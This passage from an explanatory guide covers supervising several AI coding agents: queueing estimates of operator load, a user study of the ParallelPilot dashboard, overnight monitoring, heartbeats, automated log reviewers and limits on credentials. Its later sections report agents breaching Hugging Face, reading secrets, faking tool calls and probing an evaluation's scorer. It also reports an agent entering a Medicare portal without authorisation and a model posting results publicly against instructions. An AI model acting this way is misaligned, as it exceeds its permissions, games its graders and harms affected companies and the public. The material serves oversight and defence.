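The formula works best when agents need help one after another, but in practice two may need it at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning simple tasks would keep a shared operator busy only 9% to 31% of the time, but warns that such averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long the waits can be.

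A standard queueing model roughly estimates the effect on Priya. In it, her agents run for an average of 12 minutes, then need an average of six minutes of her attention, including the time she takes to recover context. Both times vary at random, and she helps one agent at a time in the order they ask.

| Agents | Share of time Priya is busy | Average wait for her attention | Average number of agents running |
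|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | None | 0.7 |
| 2 | 60% | 2 minutes | 1.2 |
| 3 | 79% | 5 minutes | 1.6 |
| 4 | 90% | 9 minutes | 1.8 |
| 5 | 96% | 13 minutes | 1.9 |

Adding a fourth and fifth agent raises the average number running by only about a third of an agent, because they spend most of their time in the queue or with Priya. A waiting coding agent usually loses only time, whereas a drone left waiting may fly into danger. But a long queue gives Priya a reason to hurry.

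These figures assume that she notices every request at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, found that operators often didn't. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. A drone that needed help might wait because the operator was busy with another one or hadn't noticed the problem. The average time recorded was 35 seconds for waiting on a busy operator and 264 seconds for unnoticed problems. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

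Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to interaction time in the formula. If Priya's agents typically wait six minutes before she starts helping them, her fan-out is 12/(6 + 6) + 1 = 2. In the drone study, including the measured delays cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

The 36% figure came from the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became absorbed in improving the schedule and overlooked drones that needed attention. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is weak, but a developer could easily make the same mistake while refining a plan for six agents.

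Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators' performance fell markedly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the table, Priya passes that point with her third agent. The original formula sets no such limit, and the number of agents it gives would keep her busy all the time.

### Faster approval and slower review

A supervisor can raise fan-out by checking work less carefully. If Priya spent one minute on each visit and approved whatever she saw, the formula would give her 12/1 + 1 = 13 agents. Olsen and Goodrich want designers to reduce interaction time without making the results worse. But carelessly approved code may look just as good, since people often miss silent defects.

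Priya's calculation therefore has to include enough time for careful review. Suppose each agent hands over one change an hour, and each change takes 15 minutes to review. Five agents would need 75 minutes of review every hour, on top of the time she spends answering questions. She would have to run fewer agents, let finished changes pile up or review them less carefully, and the formula doesn't show which she has chosen.

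### How developers run several sessions

In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers, engineers and managers who regularly ran coding agents in parallel. Eight said they usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. Each participant's maximum ranged from three to eight, though one also described giving small, separate issues to 20 cloud sessions. Participants estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time with parallel sessions, nearly as much as with a single one.

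The match with Priya's fan-out of three is a coincidence, because her times are invented. The interviewees all worked for one research organisation and had volunteered as experienced users of parallel agents. Their habits show how many agents enthusiasts can tolerate, which may not be the number that gives the best code.

Most of the 14 developers studied by Long and colleagues had started extra sessions to fill the time they spent waiting for an agent. But all 14 found that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort, and one said that running five or six meant almost constantly answering questions or redirecting agents. The researchers identified five practices that developers used to cope.

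| Practice | What developers did | A difficulty or example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Divided the work into tasks and prepared the files, limits and success criteria for each agent | Developers often picked one main task to watch closely and left the others for later checks |
| Isolating | Kept agents away from one another's code, for example with separate branches | One developer spent longer reconciling overlapping changes than doing the tasks in sequence would have taken |
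| Logging | Wrote plans, decisions and results in text files | One developer couldn't remember or find what they had told an agent in another window |
| Observing | Arranged windows so that they could check every session at a glance | Smaller windows hid details, and people missed updates when they turned away |
| Triaging | Decided which session needed attention first | Developers sometimes found an agent waiting for an answer to a question they hadn't seen |

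Isolating agents from one another addresses another assumption behind fan-out, that the agents work independently. In *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues could predict how a team of robots would perform only under certain assumptions of independence. Coding agents on the same project often aren't independent. If two of them edit the same login file, Priya has to resolve the conflict as well as supervise each agent, so adding an agent can increase the time the others need from her.

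The interviewees most often intervened when an agent finished, asked for clarification, ran into an error, or took unexpectedly long, such as when a deployment that should have taken two or three minutes was still running after ten. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but they were the signals developers missed most. Many relied on cues such as a spinner that stops turning, which doesn't show whether the agent has finished, failed or asked a question. As with the drones, much of the delay came from problems nobody had noticed.

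### ParallelPilot

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a web application that runs alongside a developer's usual coding tools, to support these practices. Before the agents start, a language model reads the tickets (written descriptions of the required changes) and the project's code, then proposes which tasks can run together. If two tasks would change the same file, or one needs the other's result, it schedules them one after the other. The default plan uses three agents, and the developer can change it.

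ParallelPilot keeps a record of each session in three layers:

- The raw record contains the agent's events and conversation in full, with timestamps.
- The session memory is a shorter document that covers the context, decisions, progress and key events.
- The tracking summary is a one-line update for the dashboard, with a few key events.

Suppose one of Priya's agents is adding automatic retries to a program that imports customer records. She can see from the tracking summary that it has started on the retry limit, and she reads further only when she has a reason to. If she wonders why the agent chose a limit of five, she can open the session memory. If the explanation there seems odd, she can check the raw record, which contains the original exchange and the commands that followed.

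A language model writes the two shorter layers, so they can contain mistakes. Developers can also give the session memory to a later agent as background, which could carry a mistake into the next task. Priya should check an important decision against the raw record before she reuses the summary.

The dashboard has columns for done, running and next tasks, and a row for each agent's window. It updates about every 2.5 seconds. A running task has a blue card with its latest summary and the files the agent has touched. Another model checks the raw record for signs that the developer should intervene. A question, an error or long inactivity makes the card blink yellow, with a line explaining why. The developer can click through to the agent's own terminal to reply.

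When an agent reports that it has finished, the task's card turns green and prompts the developer to verify the result. The task moves to the "Done" column only after the developer confirms it. This separates the agent's claim from the developer's acceptance, but the dashboard can't show how carefully the developer checked.

### More tickets, but no more control

In August 2026, Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer worked on two small applications, one with ParallelPilot and the other with ordinary GitHub Copilot tools, and had 20 minutes and six tickets for each. The researchers varied the order of the tools and which application was paired with each tool.

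| Measure | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Participants who completed all six tickets | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Average peak number of agents | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Participants completed 63% more tickets per minute and ran about one more agent at their busiest. The last three rows are participants' own ratings. The gain in noticing was statistically significant, but the small gains in control and in redirecting agents were not.

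Participants didn't have to review or merge any code. The researchers checked only that each completed ticket corresponded to a change in the code, so a ticket with an unnoticed defect could count as complete. The experiment is good evidence that ParallelPilot helped people keep up with several agents over a short period, but not that it helped them catch more errors. If participants had also had to review the code carefully, they might have spent some of the time saved reading the extra code.

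The test also can't show which part of ParallelPilot made people faster, because participants used all the parts together. Those who reported larger improvements in planning and coordination tended to complete more additional tickets. Those who reported larger improvements in monitoring tended to feel more efficient, but these improvements had no clear link with additional tickets. The plan may therefore have increased speed more than the dashboard did, though these correlations come from only 16 people. Six of the eight participants who used ParallelPilot before the ordinary tools said they applied what they had learned from it when they switched.

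Participants' comments suggest why better awareness didn't bring more control. A developer can know that an agent is stuck without knowing how to fix its approach. Some participants also found that checking each session by hand had helped them remember what the agents were doing. They did less manual checking with ParallelPilot, and one said they ended up "not thinking as hard". Another felt inclined to keep moving through the plan and ask fewer follow-up questions. Bainbridge's plant operators faced a similar difficulty when they had to take over.

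### The cost of switching

A developer may need only ten seconds to answer an agent's question but much longer to understand it. Cummings and Mitchell call the time needed to regain the right mental picture "cognitive reorientation." They couldn't measure it because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone, but not when the operator understood its problem. A coding agent's log doesn't record when the developer understands the problem either, so it can't directly show reorientation time. Priya could roughly estimate hers by timing how long she takes from opening a session to giving her first useful instruction.

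Before the ParallelPilot experiment, 14 of the 16 participants said switching between agent sessions was mentally taxing, and 15 had trouble reconstructing agents' decisions. Their average rating of how much switching disrupted their focus fell from 4.5 to 2.7 out of 7 with ParallelPilot. The experiment may have underestimated the problem, because its 20-minute sessions gave participants much less time to forget what each agent was doing than someone who returns to four agents after a two-hour meeting would have had.

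Earlier research on computer interruptions found that it is generally best to let people decide when to deal with an interruption, except where even a small delay matters. If an agent asks what to call a button, the yellow card can wait until Priya finishes reviewing another change. If an agent is about to restart a production server, the software should hold the action and interrupt her immediately.

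A notification can reduce recovery time by including the context Priya needs. If it says "Agent 2 needs input", she has to go to the terminal to find out what happened. If it says "After five failed attempts, should the import stop or skip the record? The retry code is finished, but its tests aren't", she may be able to answer straight away. Olsen and Goodrich similarly recommended putting information on the screen so that robot operators don't have to remember it or search for it.

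Software can also choose which agent the supervisor should help next, but a poor rule may waste more time than it saves. In Olsen and Goodrich's example, software that ranks robots by lack of progress keeps one with a broken wheel at the top of the list, even though the operator should abandon it. A coding agent that lacks a password could stay at the top of a supervisor's list in the same way. Olsen and Goodrich add that automatic selection may make it harder to recover context if the operator doesn't know why the software chose a particular robot. ParallelPilot's one-line explanations should help with this, though Long and colleagues didn't test them separately.

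### Larger numbers of agents

There is little field data on developers who run many agents at once. The interviewees' estimates appear to be the best count from 2026, and they come from only 14 people. Long and colleagues also cite company reports, including one in which Cursor says that parallel agents doubled a customer's weekly pull requests. Cursor sells coding agents, and the number of pull requests doesn't show how many contained errors or how long people spent reviewing them.

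Long and colleagues describe a six-week deployment in which Kitano and colleagues ran three research agents at the same time. Even with three, the users struggled to manage the amount of information. Research is different from programming, but six weeks is long enough for problems to build up that a 20-minute test would miss.

Some developers try to supervise more agents by giving part of the supervision to other agents, a strategy Park and colleagues found in the Reddit discussions they analysed. In terms of fan-out, an agent that answers routine questions for the others lengthens their neglect time. But it also makes decisions the developer might have wanted to make, and the developer then has to check whether those decisions were sound.

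A team could experiment to choose how many agents each developer should supervise. Each developer might work with two agents for a few weeks and then with three, on similar tasks. The team would record how long agents waited, how many changes it accepted and how many of those later needed repair. A colleague who didn't know how many agents had been running could closely review a random sample of changes from each period. If adding the third agent led to more accepted changes but also more defects, the team would have to decide whether the extra output was worth the repairs.

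## What can monitoring do when nobody is watching?

Priya cannot supervise the agents while she is asleep. The harness keeps recording what they do, but any harm continues until someone notices it, understands it and acts.

### Ninety actions before anyone looks

Suppose an agent takes one action every ten seconds, and Priya checks its channel every 30 minutes. If the agent goes wrong just after a check, it can take 180 actions before she looks again. If it is equally likely to go wrong at any moment, it takes an average of 90 actions between going wrong and her next check.

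Priya then has to understand the problem and stop the agent. If she needs five minutes to understand it and one minute to stop it, the agent takes another 36 actions. The average total is

(*T*/2 + *u* + *s*) / *a*

where *T* is the time between checks, *u* the time she needs to understand the problem, *s* the time she needs to stop the agent, and *a* the time between actions.

| Time between checks | Actions before Priya looks: average (maximum) | Actions before the agent stops: average (maximum) |
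|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 15 (30) | 51 (66) |
| 30 minutes | 90 (180) | 126 (216) |
| 7 hours | 1,260 (2,520) | 1,296 (2,556) |

Checking more often helps less and less. With a check every five minutes, 36 of the 51 actions happen after Priya has looked, so she would gain more from a clearer display or a faster way to stop the agent. The seven-hour gap is realistic. Kai Zhou, the engineer at Nuro, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it ran until 5 a.m., leaving three pull requests for the morning.

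These counts matter when harm builds up, for example if an agent is corrupting customer records one at a time. An irreversible action needs only one step, so with more frequent checks Priya would just find out about it sooner.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder case. A model working on a public benchmark was told to post its results only to Slack, but it opened a public pull request on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. Little harm came of this because the pull request contained a better way to train a small model, but closing it would have been just as ineffective if it had contained a customer list.

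### When the channel goes quiet

Suppose Priya wakes at seven and finds that the agent last posted at ten past one. It may have finished or stalled, or it may still be working while its messages fail to reach Slack.

A heartbeat message helps tell these apart. It is a short message that software sends at regular intervals to show it is still running. The harness should send it, because a model can't report anything while it waits for a long command to finish. A program on another computer should raise an alert when a message doesn't arrive. If that program ran on Priya's laptop, it would stop along with the agent when the laptop went to sleep.

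Heartbeats sometimes get lost, so the program shouldn't raise an alert after a single missing one. A harness that sends a heartbeat every five minutes sends 288 a day. If one in 100 gets lost, an alert for each loss would produce about three false alarms a day. Waiting for two missing heartbeats in a row cuts this to about one every five weeks, provided the losses are independent, and adds only five minutes to the delay.

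A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is still running. It is more useful if it includes the number of tool calls so far and the time of the last result. An operator can also set a deadline, such as requiring the tests to pass by 2 a.m., to catch an agent that keeps repeating a failed step.

| What happened | Heartbeats | What else would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finished its turn | Stop after a closing message | The harness recorded the end of the turn |
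| A command is waiting for a password | Continue | The number of tool calls stays the same |
| The agent is repeating a failed step | Continue | The number of tool calls rises, but the deadline passes |
| The laptop went to sleep | Stop without a closing message | No new activity appears on any server |
| The reporting connection failed | Stop without a closing message | New commits or database requests keep appearing |

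A failed connection is the most dangerous reason for heartbeats to stop, because the agent appears to have crashed but is still acting. When heartbeats stop unexpectedly, software could suspend the agent's access to important systems until someone has checked on it.

An alert sent to Slack at 2 a.m. doesn't help if everyone is asleep. Teams that run servers keep an on-call rota, where one person agrees to answer urgent alerts at any hour. The alerting system phones that person. If they don't respond within ten minutes, it phones a second person, and if the second person doesn't respond within another ten, it can stop the agent. If two missing heartbeats trigger the alert, the agent can run for at most 30 minutes, or 180 actions at the pace above, before someone responds or the system stops it. Priya's half-hourly checks have the same worst case, but they require her to stay awake.

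### Automated reviewers of the log

An automated reviewer can read a log all night. Claude Code's classifier judges actions one at a time before they run, but harm can also come from a series of steps that each look acceptable. An agent might copy customer records into a test file at one o'clock and attach its test files to a public bug report at three. Its task allows each step, but together they publish the customers' data.

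OpenAI built a monitor for unattended work after it had to pause internal use of a model designed for very long tasks. According to OpenAI, the monitor examines the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the work and decides whether the model should continue. The monitor can therefore intervene as well as observe, but some of the steps have already happened by the time a pattern appears.

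OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It didn't publish the numbers, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its behaviour in each replay. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it had restored access. That is encouraging, but the monitor is one of the main ways OpenAI would find out about a circumvention, so any that the monitor missed may have gone unreported.

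False alarms do more harm when nobody is there to dismiss them. If the monitor wrongly pauses Priya's agent at 1 a.m., she loses the rest of the night's work. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less.

Incomplete coverage was a larger problem. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains that the company had monitored its internal coding agents and other work it considered most risky, but not every training run or other use of models with tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools.

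The new system uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence. OpenAI estimates that the system takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something concerning. For a likely breach of a critical security limit, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, an agent acting every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour, in addition to any it took before detection. According to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI is also working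 on software to end an evaluation if the people paged don't respond.

Neither the July nor the August post gives the number of alerts, the share that were false or how often someone investigated. Without those figures, another company can't estimate how many people it would need to answer the alerts. Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate reviewer can produce mostly false alarms.

Reviewers that rely on a model's written reasoning may also become less effective. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor, which OpenAI called a serious decline, although the model still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. Detectors that inspect a model's internal activity may help because they don't depend on what it writes.

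A reviewer can break without anyone noticing, and the team may take the lack of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. A smaller team could test its reviewer each night by planting a harmless event in the log that should trigger an alert. If no alert arrives, the team knows the reviewer needs attention.

### The Hugging Face breach

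Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. They were running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, so the incident is a poor guide to how often ordinary coding agents do this. But it left an unusually detailed public record of who noticed what, and when.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings, according to its report. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service. They took it offline and made repairs, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

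The leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. More detection alone wouldn't have fixed this, because the on-call staff in June had seen the alert and investigated it. They needed a rule for when to stop a run, and a way to pass their findings to someone who could connect them with the earlier reports. OpenAI's new instruction to pause unless the alert is clearly false addresses the first need, but false alarms will stop some harmless work.

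Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Dubach, summarising Hugging Face's report, writes that the first recovered action was on 9 July and that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The report's daily totals add up to 17,613 actions, or roughly one every 20 to 25 seconds if they were evenly spread. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

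The alert that led OpenAI to its agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, and in the more than five and a half hours between, agents read 956 secrets, such as access keys, including some that belonged to the security monitoring tool. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of them and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies compared their records and established that they were investigating the same incident.

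Shutting everything down took even longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but OpenAI found another copy running and shut it down on 29 July. A team that wants to stop its agents quickly needs an up-to-date list of where they are running.

### Reading the messages afterwards

In late July and August, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. At ten seconds per message or file, one person would need about 24 eight-hour days to look through the message board alone.

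METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The records also contained evidence of the agents' goals. OpenAI's report describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the evaluation's automated scorer worked. This difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers wouldn't help much if the agents were trying to fool the scorer.

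METR acknowledges that it had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents" and that a small part of the activity was missing from its data. Its researchers also mistook "PHASEONE" for a stage of the agents' project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Some of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, though OpenAI maintains that the attempts it observed didn't affect the logs that its graders and monitors use.

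### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody at OpenAI noticed for weeks. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company found the access during a wider review of its models' past behaviour, which it began after the Hugging Face breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, adds that the review covered billions of agent runs and that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August.

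| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 85 |
| 24 September | The Australian government announces the breach | 98 |

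The table uses Australian dates from September onwards. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident. The government didn't yet know that Medicare's portal had been accessed five weeks earlier. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an inquiry will examine why government systems failed to detect the access.

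OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor. But if the agent had left a way back into the portal, someone would have had four more weeks to use it while OpenAI checked. OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

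OpenAI's email then arrived in an inbox for security tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports a minister's explanation that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. With a check every 24 hours, a message should wait no longer than that. This one waited about 35 and a half hours, so either the checks were more than 24 hours apart or staff missed the message during one of them. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email. A phone call to someone on duty, with a request to confirm receipt, would probably have shortened the wait.

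### What the records made possible

The records were good enough to reconstruct both incidents. Hugging Face rebuilt a timeline of about 17,600 events using a language model on its own hardware, after AI providers' guardrails had failed to distinguish its investigators from attackers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

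The records also led to corrections. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI reported flaws to JFrog, the developer of the software its agents had attacked. The Australian government learned that an old portal needed attention, and a minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. Without stored records of past runs, OpenAI might never have discovered and disclosed the Medicare access.

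But the logs didn't stop any of the actions they recorded. Hugging Face contained the attack by cutting off access, and by then the agents had downloaded four private code repositories. Replacing a stolen key prevents its further use but doesn't delete data that was already copied. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and someone would still have had to answer the page and stop the run.

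### Safeguards that need no watcher

Before Priya goes to bed, she can limit what her agent can do. These limits work overnight without anyone reading a log.

| Safeguard | A setting for Priya's overnight run | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted credentials | The agent's key can push to one branch and read a test database | The branch fills up with bad code |
| Sandbox | The agent can reach only the project folder and one package server | A flaw in the sandbox or the package server gives wider access |
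| Reversible changes | The database keeps deleted rows for 72 hours | The agent publishes data, which nobody can recall |
| Spending limit | The harness stops the run at $40 | One cheap action does all the harm |
| Required approval | Deployments and messages to customers wait until morning | The agent does something harmful that isn't on the list |

A coding agent that runs under a developer's account can often do whatever the developer can. Priya can instead give it a separate key that covers only the task and expires at 6 a.m. The server enforces the key's limits, so they hold even if the agent loses or misinterprets her instructions. Separate keys also stop one agent's problem from spreading to the others. After the outage in early July, OpenAI removed a credential that many of its research workloads had shared. Gusto, the software company, routes its agents' requests to outside tools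 through a central checkpoint that gives each agent narrow permissions.

The Hugging Face breach shows that a sandbox can fail. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for software that runs model-generated code, and has designed its network controls so that one compromised service doesn't give access to the internet. Two barriers are much better than one only if they can fail independently. If both rely on the same package server, a flaw in that server may defeat both.

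Reversible changes give people more time to react. The undo period must be long enough for someone to look, understand the problem and restore the data. A 24-hour period covers an ordinary night but not a weekend, since there are 63 hours between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday. A 72-hour period would leave nine hours on Monday for the repair. The agent must not be able to delete the backup or shorten the undo period.

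A spending limit restricts how long an agent can keep repeating itself. If each action costs five cents and takes ten seconds, a seven-hour run costs $126. A limit of $40 stops it after 800 actions, or about two and a quarter hours. The harness or the model provider has to enforce the limit, since an email saying that the run has passed $40 does nothing until someone reads it. Spending is a poor measure of harm, so Priya might also limit the consequences of the agent's actions. For example, the database could refuse any command that deletes more than 100 rows.

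Approval should be required for actions that are rare and hard to undo. Priya should list these actions in advance. A short list makes her less likely to start approving requests without reading them. The system that carries out the action, such as the deployment server, should check that she has approved it. If she doesn't answer within a set time, the system should treat the request as refused. The agent can work on other parts of the task while it waits.

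Some actions don't need an approval option. Engineers at Nuro use their settings to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole folders, and leave the remaining decisions to auto mode. It makes sense to apply the fixed rules first, because auto mode's classifier misses some dangerous commands, while a fixed rule blocks every command that matches it.

These limits can also stop useful work. An agent that can't reach a package server may be unable to install something it needs, and Priya may find in the morning that it stopped after ten minutes. She can reduce that risk by choosing suitable tasks. Zhou's team gives its overnight agents work with a measurable goal, such as improving a score on a set of driving tests, and the pull requests can wait for review. If a task requires an irreversible change to the live customer database, Priya should start it when she is at her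 desk.
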